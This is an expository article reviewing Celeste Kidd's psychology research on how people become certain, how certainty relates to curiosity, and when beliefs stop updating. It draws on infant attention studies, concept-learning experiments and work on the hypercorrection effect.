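# Celeste Kidd's research on certainty, curiosity and when beliefs stop changing

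## Kidd's account of how people come to feel they know something

Celeste Kidd is a professor of psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, where her laboratory studies how people form beliefs, from infancy into adulthood. Her research starts from the limits on people's time and attention. Wade and Kidd, in *Influence of Topic Knowledge on Curiosity* (2020), point out that a person can learn only a small part of the world's information in a lifetime. This raises the question of what makes someone attend to one thing and then turn to another. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in their review *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, call the infant's version of this problem the sampling problem. An infant has to pick out a portion of its surroundings small enough to learn from, and the portion worth picking changes as the infant learns more.

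In Kidd's account, people look for information until they feel that they know something, and then turn their attention elsewhere. She thinks this usually serves them well. But people can feel that they know something on little evidence, and once they stop looking, they are less likely to discover that they are wrong. Kidd has applied this reasoning to recommender systems (the software that chooses which video or post a person sees next) and to chatbots, notably in a 2023 article in *Science*.

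### Certainty, curiosity and belief updating

Certainty, which psychologists often call confidence, is a person's own sense of how likely they are to be right. Baer and Kidd, in *Learning with certainty in childhood* (2022), describe it as a signal about the quality of one's own mental states, which distinguishes it from probabilities in the world. If two of every three marbles in a bag are blue, the chance of drawing a blue one is two in three whatever anyone thinks. Certainty also differs from the actual probability that the person is right. Someone can feel 90 percent sure of each of ten quiz answers and get only six right. Psychologists call a person well calibrated when their certainty matches how often they are right. Young children tend to be overconfident, and their calibration improves with age.

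The feeling of certainty is still informative. For instance, three- to five-year-olds report more certainty when they correctly remember whether they have seen a picture. But Baer and Kidd note that people cannot tell from the feeling alone why an answer seems right or how they arrived at it. A run of lucky guesses may therefore feel much like knowledge.

Researchers have no agreed definition of curiosity. On one common view, it is the search for information for its own sake rather than for some benefit, such as making a better bet. Kidd and Hayden find that distinction hard to apply because infants and monkeys cannot report their motives. They settle for calling curiosity a "drive state for information", comparable to the drives for food and water. The comparison has some experimental support. Hayden and two colleagues let monkeys choose between gambles for juice, some of which revealed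 the result about two seconds before the juice was due. Knowing early could not change the outcome, yet the monkeys gave up some juice to find out. The experimenters estimated the value of the information at about 25 percent of the value of the reward.

In practice, experimenters treat curiosity as the wish to get a piece of information, and they measure it by asking people for ratings or recording what they choose to look at. Baer and Kidd define it more narrowly, as a drive to reduce uncertainty. Their definition rules out curiosity in a person who feels certain, so no experiment could find it there. If curiosity is simply the wish for information, a person might feel certain and still want to hear more, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

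Belief updating means changing a belief, or one's confidence in it, in response to new evidence. The usual standard for doing this well is Bayesian learning, which combines the old belief with the new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. By that standard, some stubbornness is rational, because weak evidence against a well-founded belief should hardly change it. Stubbornness becomes a problem when a person is more certain than the evidence warrants.

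### Infants who look away

The account grew out of experiments that Kidd ran at the University of Rochester with Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin. Developmental psychologists had long suspected that infants attend most to things that are somewhat new to them, and lose interest both in what they already know and in what they cannot make sense of. But they had no independent measure of how complex something was for an infant. They judged complexity by eye, or inferred it from how long infants looked, which was the behaviour it was supposed to explain. In *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin calculated it instead.

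Each infant, seven or eight months old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen with an eye-tracker. The parent wore a visor and listened to music through headphones to avoid influencing the child. In the one-box experiment, a patterned box opened and closed every two seconds, and each time it either contained a toy or was empty. Each of the 42 displays had a new box, a new toy and a set probability that the toy would appear, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A display ran until the infant looked away from the screen for more than one second or a minute had passed.

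To work out how predictable each event was, the researchers used an ideal learner: a computer model that weighs every possibility by the evidence seen so far. Here the possibilities were all the rates at which the toy might appear. The model started from the assumption that every outcome was equally likely and then kept count. With the settings the researchers chose, this amounts to adding one to each count. If $k$ different events are possible, and event $i$ has occurred $c_i$ times among the $N$ events so far, the probability that it comes next is

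$$p_i = \frac{c_i + 1}{N + k}$$

and its complexity, also known as surprisal, is $-\log_2 p_i$, in bits. Take a ball that has appeared on ten reveals out of ten. Its chance of appearing again is 11/12, which makes another appearance worth only 0.13 bits. An empty box has a chance of 1/12 and is worth 3.6 bits. The counts change after every event, so the same sight can be dull at one point in a sequence and startling at another. Most earlier infant studies had compared average looking times. Kidd and her colleagues tried to predict the particular event at which an infant would give up.

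Infants were most likely to look away when an event's complexity was very low or very high, and least likely in between, so the graph of looking away against complexity is U-shaped. In the one-box experiment, they were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with roughly a 42 percent chance of happening.

The effect in that experiment was weak. Kidd and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for the ordinary drift of attention over a sequence. Among the 42 infants, an event one standard deviation from average complexity raised the probability of looking away by a factor of only 1.05 (p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). A three-box experiment with 30 infants and 32 sequences, in which one of three objects popped up from its box at each step, gave a clearer result. The factor there was 1.31, and it rose to 1.43 when the model also included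 which object tended to follow which. In the simpler of these two analyses, infants looked away from predictable events more readily than from surprising ones.

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, in *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* (2014), repeated the exercise with sounds such as a flute note, a closing door or a train whistle. The box on the screen kept revealing the same toy, so that only the sounds varied. Among 34 infants the U held up for the model that tracked which sound followed which, with a factor of 1.15. For the model that merely counted sounds, it disappeared once the researchers controlled for the general pattern of looking away. The data were also thin. In 40.9 percent of trials the infant watched for fewer than four sounds, which the researchers considered too few to form an expectation. After this and other exclusions, each infant contributed an average of 11.5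 of the 32 sequences. (A looser cut-off of three sounds gave much the same pattern.)

Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, found the same U in five rhesus macaques, which received water at regular intervals wherever they looked. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, reported that Japanese macaques playing a touchscreen game without rewards pressed buttons in ways that recreated intermediate uncertainty.

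It is less clear why infants behave like this. Kidd favors the explanation that they are managing their own learning, avoiding effort on what they already know or cannot yet use. In the paper on sounds, though, Kidd and colleagues allow that a much more automatic filter in the perceptual system could produce the same curve by discarding observations that are either uninformative or too odd to trust. Neither paper tested whether infants who attended in this way learned more. Kidd raised another possibility in *Celeste Kidd, UC Berkeley* (2022), a podcast by the AI company Imbue. A baby faced with a very unpredictable sequence might conclude that it is random, which would leave nothing further to work out. If so, infants may stop attending at both ends of the U because they think they have understood the sequence.

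The later account draws mainly on the predictable end of the curve, where attention moves on once there is little left to learn. The experiments did not measure certainty, however. The bits come from the model's tally of events, and seven-month-olds cannot say how sure they are. Baer and Kidd acknowledge that research on curiosity usually defines uncertainty by how unpredictable the surroundings are, and that it remains an open question how far curiosity follows a person's own sense of what they know.

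### From a few successes to a fixed belief

Kidd states the general account most directly in the podcast and in a report on a research fellowship, Jacobs Foundation's *Celeste Kidd*. It has three links:

1. A few recent successes make people certain.
2. Certainty ends curiosity.
3. People who are certain rarely revise.

Suppose a gardener decides that coffee grounds keep slugs away, then sees no slugs for two weeks, perhaps only because the weather is dry. She now feels sure of her method, so she stops reading about slugs and checking the untreated beds for comparison. When a neighbour says coffee grounds did nothing for his lettuces, she assumes he used too little.

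The claim about recent success is an experimental finding. Kidd told the Imbue podcast that her group wanted to know whether people's certainty follows the strength of the evidence, given how many rival explanations there are, or something else. She said the best predictor of whether people say they are certain is recent feedback, that is, whether they were told their last few answers were right. This holds even when they have begun to get answers wrong. She was describing experiments from 2018 in which adults learned an unfamiliar concept by trial and error, and she limited the result to "this type of conceptual reasoning". In the Jacobs Foundation report, she drops that limit and offers a wider interpretation, writing that people become very confident in a new idea after a few pieces of confirming feedback.

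Kidd told Imbue that people lose curiosity and disengage when they reach "some threshold level of certainty". The Jacobs Foundation report uses the same phrase and adds that boredom sets in when people judge, by rough rules of thumb, that they understand something well enough. This keeps them from spending all their effort on one subject. Kidd thinks this works pretty well most of the time in the natural world but leads to systematic errors in some settings, because people past the threshold stop sampling information and stop checking whether they should still be confident.

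Kidd's account rests partly on experiments. Baer and Kidd report that three-year-olds, chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys look inside a tube less often if they have watched someone hide an item there. Kidd and Hayden cite a 2009 study by Kang and colleagues in which adults were most curious about the answer to a trivia question when they had some idea of it but lacked confidence, and least curious when they had no clue or were extremely confident. Kidd's laboratory later ran its own trivia experiments.

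The threshold is an interpretation. Kidd gives no number for it in either statement and does not say whether it differs between people or subjects. It also has to fit with Baer and Kidd's view that certainty is a continuum, and their discussion of help-seeking suggests how it could. A child can feel any degree of certainty about a sum but must either ask the teacher or not, so there is some level of certainty at which the child stops asking. Baer and Kidd call that level the criterion. Kidd's threshold could be a similar criterion for whether to keep looking for information. Curiosity might instead fade gradually as certainty grows, with no threshold, and a finding that confident people are less curious would be consistent with either explanation.

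Kidd told Imbue that once people have become certain of something, it is "very hard to motivate a person to revise that belief". Baer and Kidd cite earlier research that found adults and children are unlikely to change a belief they hold with high confidence, even when the conflicting evidence also comes with high confidence. They add that this habit can be useful because it gives people with well-calibrated confidence some protection against other people's confident mistakes.

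The research they cite is about people who resist contrary evidence when they meet it. Kidd's account also implies that people who have stopped looking may never meet that evidence. The gardener with her slugs has both problems. She ignores her neighbour, and she has stopped making the comparison that might have corrected her without him.

Connecting these steps into one sequence is also Kidd's interpretation, and she has stated it more cautiously in some places than in others. When the 2018 experiments came out, ZME Science quoted her as saying that people who make a couple of correct predictions from "a crazy theory" can get stuck in it and "may not be as interested in gathering more information". Baer and Kidd are just as cautious, writing that a string of lucky guesses could make learners so confident that they stop collecting the data they would need to correct themselves. The claim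 is unhedged in the podcast and the fellowship report, which both describe people as disengaging once they are certain enough.

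## What makes people feel certain

The first link in Kidd's account, that recent success leads to certainty, rests on experiments she ran with Louis Martí, then a doctoral student, and two other colleagues. Earlier research had produced mixed results. When people judge simple sights and sounds, their confidence tends to follow the quality of the evidence. But Martí's dissertation, *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs* (2021), describes a study in which people guessed the results of football games, and extra information about past games made them more certain but no more accurate. Nobody had measured how certainty changes while people work out an abstract rule, which is closer to how the gardener formed her theory about coffee grounds.

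### The meaning of "daxxy"

Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018), in *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, recruited 552 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant had to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy". They saw one object at a time, which was red or green, large or small, and a triangle or a square. Everyone saw all eight possible objects three times, for a total of 24 trials. On each trial, participants guessed whether the object was a daxxy and were told whether they were right. They also answered yes or no when asked if they were certain what "daxxy" meant.

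Each person had to find one of ten rules. The easiest was "red". Others combined two features, as in "red and small" or "red or small", and the hardest used all three. Under one of these, an object was a daxxy if it had an odd number of the properties red, small and square. A large red triangle was a daxxy because it had one of these properties, but a small red triangle was not because it had two.

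To work out how certain people should have been, the researchers built another ideal learner. The one in the infant studies kept a tally of events, whereas this one weighs rules. It starts by giving every rule a probability, with simpler rules getting more. After each object, it updates them:

$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{labels so far}) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times P(\text{labels so far} \mid \text{rule})$$

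Entropy then measures, in bits, how much uncertainty is left among the rules. If rule $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose only three rules could define a daxxy, "red", "red and small" and "red or small", and all three start out equally likely. The entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Then a large red object turns out to be a daxxy. This rules out "red and small", leaves the other two rules with a probability of one half each, and lowers the entropy to 1 bit. Learning whether a small green object is a daxxy would identify the rule, because "red" excludes it and "red or small" includes it.

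The actual model had infinitely many rules to choose from, so the researchers drew a million samples and kept the best 1,000 rules for each trial. They also allowed for noise by making a rule less probable after it failed, instead of eliminating it. The learner combines evidence ideally, but the researchers set the amount of noise to match participants' accuracy as closely as possible.

They calculated two kinds of entropy from the model. One measured uncertainty about the rule, as in the example, and the other, domain entropy, measured uncertainty about which objects belong. The two can differ because some rules pick out exactly the same objects. For example, no evidence could distinguish "red" from "red and small, or red and large." Someone who can sort all eight objects correctly has good reason to feel certain even if several rules are still possible under the model, so domain entropy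 seems the fairer standard.

### How well recent success predicts certainty

Martí and his colleagues tested 38 possible predictors of certainty, counting variants of the same measure. Some came from the model and others from participants' behaviour, such as their total number of correct answers and their local accuracy, the share of their last two to five answers that were right.

The model predicted people's accuracy reasonably well ($R^2$ = 0.50), so people generally did better on the rules it predicted would be easier. It predicted their certainty less well. The best predictor of certainty was their accuracy over the last five trials, which accounted for 58 percent of the variance.

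The researchers then put the leading predictors into one regression and standardized the weights so they could be compared. Local accuracy had a weight of 0.69 and total correct answers 0.54. Domain entropy had a weight of -0.34, so people were less certain when the evidence left more doubt about which objects belonged. Trial number (on a logarithmic scale) had a weight of -0.60, so people with the same number of right answers were less certain if they had taken more trials to get them. Uncertainty about the rule itself added little (-0.10, p = 0.054). These weights are approximate because the predictors overlap and the results shifted somewhat depending on which ones were included.

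Domain entropy scored even higher than 58 percent on the same measure, but that measure uses average certainty for each rule and trial and ignores differences between individuals. Local accuracy did better in the models that allowed for differences between people and rules, which Martí and colleagues consider more reliable. They acknowledge that behavioural measures may have an advantage, because the model gives the same figure to everyone who has seen the same objects. If one participant stops paying attention, her accuracy and certainty may both fall, and only the behavioural measures will reflect that.

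The result did hold up when the question changed. In another experiment, 536 people did the same task but answered "Are you certain you're right?" about each guess. Local accuracy, now including the current guess, explained 70 percent of the variance, against 61 percent for domain entropy, the best of the model's measures. Martí reports a further version in which 535 people rated their certainty about the word on a five-point scale. The figures were 77 and 69 percent. (This also shows that the yes-or-no format did not produce the result, though neither format tests Kidd's idea of a threshold.)

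So recent success is a modestly better predictor of certainty each time, but the evidence also matters. A measure based only on the objects people had seen accounted for well over half of the variance in average certainty, and in the first experiment it still had a clear effect after the researchers controlled for how well people were doing.

### Feedback and accuracy

The researchers compared people's own performance with the calculations of an ideal learner, and both are related to being right. The university's press release, which Medical Xpress published on 4 September 2018 as *Why we stick to false beliefs* (2018), carried the subtitle "Feedback trumps hard evidence". This could easily lead readers to conclude that feedback, and not accuracy, makes people certain, which is misleading because local accuracy is a kind of accuracy.

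Participants reported high certainty only on rules where their accuracy was also high. They became somewhat more certain on rules where their accuracy never rose above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and Martí and colleagues think this may be overconfidence. Still, the averages do not show a large group of people who were sure of a rule they had failed to learn.

Martí told Live Science that a person who got the first 19 answers wrong and the last five right would probably claim to be certain. This example was hypothetical. Someone guessing at random would get 19 wrong answers in a row about once in 524,000 attempts.

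This person may also not be making a mistake. On a yes-or-no question, learning that a guess was wrong reveals the correct answer just as surely as learning that it was right. After 24 trials she has the same evidence as someone who got everything right, and five correct answers in a row may mean that she has finally worked out the rule. An ideal learner weighs all the rules at once and doesn't need to check its recent accuracy. But the researchers suggest that people may hold only one rule in mind at a time, in which case it makes sense for them to check how well that rule has been working lately.

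But the check can mislead them. If the rule is "red or small" and a participant believes it is "red", she will be wrong only about the two small green objects. When five of the eight objects come up at random, there is an 11 percent chance that neither is among them and she gets all five right with the wrong rule. Martí describes this danger in his dissertation, along with the opposite one, in which someone with the right rule makes a few slips and becomes less certain than they should be. The small green objects were bound to appear eventually in the experiment, but outside it a person may go for years without meeting the case that would expose the error.

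Kidd applied the finding to belief in a flat Earth, telling Live Science that a flat horizon could serve as positive feedback for someone who holds that belief. This is a looser sense of feedback than in the experiment, where participants were told truthfully whether each answer was right. The horizon looks flat from the ground whether or not the Earth is flat. Martí told the same outlet that beliefs like this are likely more complicated than the daxxy task.

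A more basic problem with saying that feedback makes people certain is that the researchers never varied it at random, for instance by giving some participants misleading feedback. Someone who understands the rule will answer correctly and feel certain, and she might feel just as certain without feedback. This could partly explain the correlation between recent accuracy and certainty.

Martí and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. If certainty reflected understanding, it should predict whether the current answer is right, and in the first experiment it predicted this very poorly. But a single yes-or-no answer is a crude test of understanding, because a guess is right half the time, and an average over five answers varies less by chance. It is also unclear whether participants reported their certainty before or after learning if their latest answer was right. According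 to the article, they saw the feedback first, but according to the appendix of Martí's dissertation, it came at the end of the trial.

The researchers came closest to isolating the effect of feedback in an experiment that gave participants none. They showed 577 people all eight objects at once, each labelled as a daxxy or not, and asked whether they were certain what the word meant. Participants then sorted the same eight objects from memory. The model's measures predicted certainty no better than in the first experiment, which suggests that feedback had not simply kept people from using the evidence there. The best predictor was how many objects people later sorted correctly, and the researchers concluded that people base certainty on their own performance even without feedback.

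That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the order of events, because participants reported their certainty before they sorted the objects and so could not have inferred it from how well they sorted them. A simpler explanation is that they had some sense of how much they had learned. The model was also a poor standard in this experiment, since it did not predict accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.02). Everyone with the same rule saw the same eight labelled objects, so the model's measures could not explain why one of them felt certain and another did not. The experiment does show that certainty can go along with accuracy when people have had no feedback.

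### A version for children

In 2021, Martí wrote that no one knew whether children's certainty works the same way. Yang, Martí and colleagues, including Kidd, studied this question in 71 children aged four to eight in *Emergence of certainty representations for guiding concept learning* (2024). They simplified the task to four objects (red or green, square or triangle), five rules and 12 trials. After each guess, the children showed how sure they were by pointing to one of three pictures of a child looking more or less confident, and then found out whether they were right.

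As in adults, accuracy over the last three trials and the current one was the best predictor of certainty for the group as a whole. Yang and colleagues compared predictors by their Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for how well a statistical model fits the data, where lower is better. Recent accuracy scored 965.4, clearly better than the 987.9 for the best measure from the ideal learner.

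The researchers then split the children by age, at a little over six. Among the 36 older children, the gap in favour of recent accuracy grew to almost 30 points. Among the 35 younger children, the ideal learner predicted certainty better than recent accuracy did. Yang and colleagues conclude that young children's certainty follows the strength of the evidence, and that people come to rely on feedback as they grow older. They add that this may make younger children less susceptible to social influences on their beliefs.

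The study gives good reason to think that recent success predicts certainty from about the age of six, but the evidence for younger children is much weaker. In the younger group, the ideal learner's best measure scored 527.8 and the best measure of recent accuracy scored 528.5, and researchers usually treat a gap of less than two points as too small to favour either. The younger children's certainty was about equally hard to predict by either method, perhaps because four- and five-year-olds use a confidence scale less consistently. Whether younger children are better at judging the evidence remains open.

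### Confidence when no one says who is right

People usually form beliefs without being told whether they are right. Mills, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed a rule-learning task to reflect this in *Towards a model of confidence judgments in concept learning*. In the task, 150 people worked out which particles could pass through a series of filters. One filter might let through only red triangles. Participants saw an example of what the filter did, predicted which of eight new particles would get through, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They did this five times for each of six filters and never learned whether their predictions were correct. All the examples stayed on the screen, so memory played little part.

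Confidence followed accuracy closely all the same, with a correlation of 0.71. Adding people's earlier accuracy on the same filter made almost no difference. This is a different picture from the daxxy experiments, in which past performance was the main predictor. Mills and colleagues suggest that people may rely on feedback when they have it, but plainly do not need it to form a sense of how likely they are to be right. (They also varied the wording and found no meaningful difference between asking people how confident they were, how certain they were or how strongly they believed they were correct.)

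Entropy predicted confidence poorly in the filter task too, with a correlation of only -0.29. The probability that Mills and colleagues' model gave to each participant's own answer was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. Unlike entropy, this measure differs between two people who have seen the same evidence and answered differently. This supports the caveat that the model's measures in the daxxy study may have done badly partly because they took no account of the individual. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Martí and colleagues included a similar measure and it was not the best predictor in any of their experiments.

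### Is perception any different?

Martí and colleagues contrast their result with perception and memory for facts, where they think people's certainty does follow the probability of being right. They base this on *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence* (Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs, 2016). In that paper's main experiment, five people heard a stream of clicks in each ear, chose the faster stream and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, over about 22,000 trials in total.

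Sanders and colleagues had worked out what the ratings should look like if people were reporting the probability that they were right. As the choice gets easier, confidence should rise on correct answers and fall on wrong ones. It should fall on wrong answers because a person gets an easy trial wrong only when random noise in hearing barely outweighs the real difference between the streams, so the difference they hear seems slight. When the streams are equally fast, confidence should be in the middle of the scale, because noise still makes one of them sound faster. The ratings showed all of these patterns, as did those of 27 other people who judged which of two countries had the larger population and received no feedback.

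Later research has cast doubt on what the patterns prove. In *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019) showed that confidence based on true probability is not always lower for errors on easier trials. If people can also tell how easy a trial is, their confidence should be higher on easier trials, whether their answers are right or wrong. Adler and Ma (2018) raise another difficulty in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*. The click task varied only the difference between the two rates. The bigger that difference seems, the more likely the answer is to be right, so a person who reported how big it seemed would give the same ratings as one who worked out the probability.

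Adler and Ma therefore varied the tilt of a shape and how clearly it could be seen. Eleven people sorted the shapes into two categories and rated their confidence, with no feedback on individual answers during the test. They were rightly less confident when the image was unclear. But simple rules of thumb that combined tilt and clarity fitted their ratings far better than the true probability of being right did. The same held in a second experiment with feedback after every answer.

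Researchers still disagree about what makes people feel certain. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, describe "a substantial debate" among accounts based on probability, on the strength of the evidence and on rules of thumb. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (2024) reports that people's confidence ratings in another perceptual task best fit a somewhat miscalibrated probability calculation. It adds that feedback after each trial might improve people's calibration. If so, feedback would bring their certainty closer to their actual accuracy, at least when it is honest and plentiful.

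The contrast between perception and abstract rules is therefore less sharp than Martí and colleagues made it. In both areas, people are generally more confident when they are more likely to be right, and they seem to judge how confident to be partly by using shortcuts. The daxxy experiments suggest that one shortcut in learning rules is to go by whether the last few answers were right.

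## Whether certainty ends curiosity and stops belief change

Kidd also holds that once people feel certain, they lose curiosity and then seldom revise their beliefs. But saying that someone's beliefs have stopped updating can mean that the person has stopped looking for evidence, gives new evidence less weight than it deserves, or has reached a point where no evidence would change their mind. Evidence of one of these problems is not evidence of the others. The gardener who no longer checks her untreated beds might give up on coffee grounds at once if she saw a slug crawl across them. Her neighbour might read about slugs every week and explain away whatever he dislikes.

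### Looking for more information

Kidd's laboratory used trivia questions to study how curiosity relates to how much people think they know. In *The role of prior knowledge and curiosity in learning*, Wade and Kidd (2019) asked people 100 questions, such as the name of the ship on which Charles Darwin made his voyage. For each question, participants typed their best guess, rated from 1 to 7 how close they thought it was, said whether they thought it was correct, and rated their curiosity about the answer. They then saw the answer, regardless of how curious they had said they were. Three research assistants separately rated how close each guess actually was.

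Among the 87 people in the analysis, curiosity had a correlation of 0.23 with how close people thought their guess was, and only 0.09 with how close it actually was. What people thought they knew therefore predicted their curiosity better than what they did know, which fits Kidd's account. But both correlations are small. Perceived closeness accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in curiosity.

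People were more curious when they felt closer to knowing the answer. This doesn't contradict Kidd, because the main analysis covered only wrong guesses that people believed were wrong. They had some idea of the answer but knew they didn't have it, so the result doesn't show what happens to curiosity when people think they know the answer.

Wade and Kidd arrived at this set of guesses by leaving out 1,598 correct ones and 1,093 wrong ones that people thought were correct. These confident wrong guesses made up 13 percent of all answers. They bear most directly on Kidd's account because people reported how much they wanted to see the answer while mistakenly believing they were right.

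Wade and Kidd report that, across all the guesses, people were more curious when they thought their guess was correct, which goes against the account. But an earlier version of the study, described in the appendix, had found the reverse with 40 participants (35 of them analysed). Participants in the earlier version answered the question "Do you know the correct answer?", while those in the later one said whether they thought their guess was correct. Wade and Kidd suggest that the later question may have made people keener to find out whether they had guessed right, but say they cannot definitively explain the difference.

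The two questions may also measure different levels of certainty. Someone who is 60 percent sure of a guess would probably say she thinks it is correct, but not that she knows the answer. In the 2009 trivia study by Kang and colleagues, people with about that much confidence were the most curious. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish her from someone who has no doubt.

The laboratory's next experiment recorded people's choices as well as their stated curiosity. In 2020, Wade and Kidd had 215 people listen to news stories about popular figures, invented so that nobody could already know them from an earlier interest. Each story paused after one to five sentences, with one to five still to come. Participants rated how curious they were about the rest and how much of the story they thought they knew, then chose whether to hear the end or skip to the next story.

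Curiosity was highest when people thought they knew a moderate amount of the story. It also predicted their choices, with a rise of one standard deviation in curiosity multiplying the odds of listening to the end by five. This supports the idea that people move on when they feel they know enough. However, the evidence is weakest for people who feel they know nearly everything, the group that matters most to Kidd's account. Participants always made their ratings with at least one sentence left, so few of them reported knowing nearly the whole story, and Wade and Kidd left the true shape of the curve relating curiosity to perceived knowledge for later work to establish. Knowing most of a story is also different from being certain, since a listener can be quite sure that she has heard only half.

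Janet Metcalfe, a psychologist at Columbia University, and her colleagues have measured certainty more finely. They predict that curiosity peaks in the region of proximal learning, meaning material that a person has almost mastered. In *Curiosity* (2023), Metcalfe, Vuorre and colleagues ran ten experiments in which people answered general knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They criticize Wade and Kidd for dropping the confident errors, which they call "the critical questions".

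In one experiment, 80 students learned whether they had answered correctly on half of the questions, without seeing the answer, and then rated their curiosity. When they heard that they were right, their curiosity fell from about 53 points out of 100 to about 9. This is the clearest demonstration that certainty can end curiosity. The drop was harmless because the feedback was true and these students already had the answer. In the daxxy experiments, by contrast, a person could hear that her guess was right and still have the wrong rule.

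When the students heard that they were wrong, their curiosity depended on how sure they had been. It was 17 points higher than without feedback for answers given with 90 percent confidence, but hardly changed for those given with 10 percent confidence.

The answers without feedback are closest to Kidd's case, since people had only their own sense of certainty to go on. For correct answers, curiosity peaked at moderate confidence and then declined. For wrong answers, where losing curiosity would do the most harm, there was no overall decline as confidence rose. At 90 percent confidence, people were about 15 points more curious about their errors than about their correct answers. The gap appeared in all four comparisons that Metcalfe and colleagues made, and ranged from 7 to 23 points. They suspect that people feel a faint sense of conflict that affects their curiosity but not their confidence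 ratings, but they have no firm explanation.

Disagreement could also bring curiosity back. In another experiment, participants saw a false answer, supposedly from another participant. Among those who had been right and 90 percent sure of their own answer, seeing the false one raised curiosity by about 12 points compared with seeing no other answer. If Kidd's threshold exists, people who have crossed it can evidently cross back.

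These experiments do not settle whether there is a threshold or a gradual decline. Baer and Kidd describe word-learning research in which the decline looks gradual. Children aged two to eight sought help least often when they knew a word or the evidence was clear, more often when they could work out the meaning by elimination, and most often when two meanings were equally likely. But the average could look gradual even if each child had a sharp cut-off, as long as the cut-offs differed between children.

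### Giving new evidence its proper weight

People who do meet new evidence may still change their minds very little. Whether this is a mistake depends on where they started. Under Bayesian learning, evidence multiplies the odds that a person gives to a belief:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{belief is true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{belief is false})}$$

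Two people can give the same evidence exactly the right weight and still change their beliefs by different amounts. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The odds in favor of the belief then fall to a quarter of what they were. Someone who thought the belief 50 percent likely had odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 4, or 20 percent. Someone who thought it 95 percent likely had odds of 19 to 1, which become 19 to 4, or about 83 percent. The first person drops 30 points and the second only 12.

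So if people who are certain change their beliefs less, that alone doesn't show that they neglect evidence. To show neglect, a researcher has to know how strong the evidence was and check whether the odds moved enough. If the 95 percent believer treated the same evidence as only two to one, she would end at about 90 percent, which is an error but looks much like correct updating.

The example also shows how much depends on whether people keep looking for evidence. If the person who started at 95 percent sees two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, her confidence falls from 83 to 54 percent and then to 23. If she stops looking at 83 percent, she remains fairly sure of something false, even though she has reasoned correctly about everything she has seen.

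In *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, Orticio, Martí and Kidd (2022) studied how much weight people give to a belief's popularity. They showed American adults 30 statements connected with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as "The earth is flat". Participants rated how likely each statement was to be true and estimated how many people out of 100 believed it. Participants then saw the statements again, along with how many of ten survey respondents supposedly agreed. For half of the statements, this figure roughly matched the participant's own estimate. For the other half, it was 40 points higher, so someone who had guessed 19 in 100 would see six in ten.

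Among the 366 people analysed in the first experiment, the higher figures raised belief by 5.4 points and the matching figures raised it by 0.5 points. In a second experiment, which had 202 people and a cover story about a memory test, the increases were 6.6 and 1.2 points respectively.

Orticio and colleagues measured certainty as the distance of the first rating from 50 percent. The extra effect of high popularity was about 5 points for someone of average certainty. Their regression implies an effect of about 8 points for someone one standard deviation less certain and 2 points for someone one standard deviation more certain. Much of this decline with certainty came from the statements with matching figures, where more certain people unexpectedly raised their ratings more. The researchers attribute this to the study's design: certain people's own views were further from their estimates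 of what others thought, so even the matching figures were further from what they believed. The predicted effect of certainty remained after the researchers controlled for this.

They call the pattern rational, and its direction is what the formula predicts. But they tested only the direction and did not calculate how far each person's belief should have moved, so people who were certain may have given the figures their full weight or somewhat less.

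The study also has little to do with people who are certain of something false. The researchers excluded ratings above 60 percent in favour of a fringe belief, because they could not add 40 points to the popularity of such statements. They report that this made no important difference to the results. The most certain people remaining in the analysis were sure that the fringe beliefs were wrong. Certainty is useful to someone who knows that the Earth is round when it leads her to pay little attention to six strangers who think it is flat.

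Baer and Kidd reach a similarly mixed conclusion from research on children and adults. Preschoolers generally believed an adult who said that a prize had fallen somewhere unexpected, but they became skeptical when they could be certain it was somewhere else. Children also trusted a partner more when the partner sounded confident and when the children's own evidence made their belief only probable. These responses are sensible, but Baer and Kidd see an exception when people resist evidence that is as certain as their own beliefs.

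Under the formula, a person who is 95 percent sure and hears an independent opinion that deserves odds of 19 to 1 the other way should end at 50 percent. If she resists and stays near 95 percent, she is clearly giving the evidence too little weight, unless she has good reason to distrust the other person's confidence.

People do not always dismiss such opinions. In another experiment, Metcalfe and colleagues showed 48 people correct answers that had supposedly come from another participant. Those who had been confident and wrong were somewhat less inclined to believe the other answer than those who had been unsure, but they still thought there was a considerable chance it was right.

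### Confident mistakes that people correct

The hypercorrection effect also complicates the claim that people who are certain rarely revise their beliefs. After seeing the right answer, people are more likely to correct mistakes they made with high confidence than mistakes they made with low confidence.

Metcalfe and her colleague Brady Butterfield found the effect in 2001, though they had expected the opposite. Butterfield and Metcalfe recount in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (2006) that participants answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence and saw the correct answer whenever they were wrong. They were retested after five minutes, according to a later paper, *Predicting as a learning strategy*. The 23 people who had made errors at every level of confidence corrected 61 percent of their low-confidence errors, 81 percent of the medium ones and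 87 percent of the high ones. They had not simply forgotten their old answers. When they had to list three possible answers at the retest, they included 77 percent of their confident errors but usually marked the right answer as correct.

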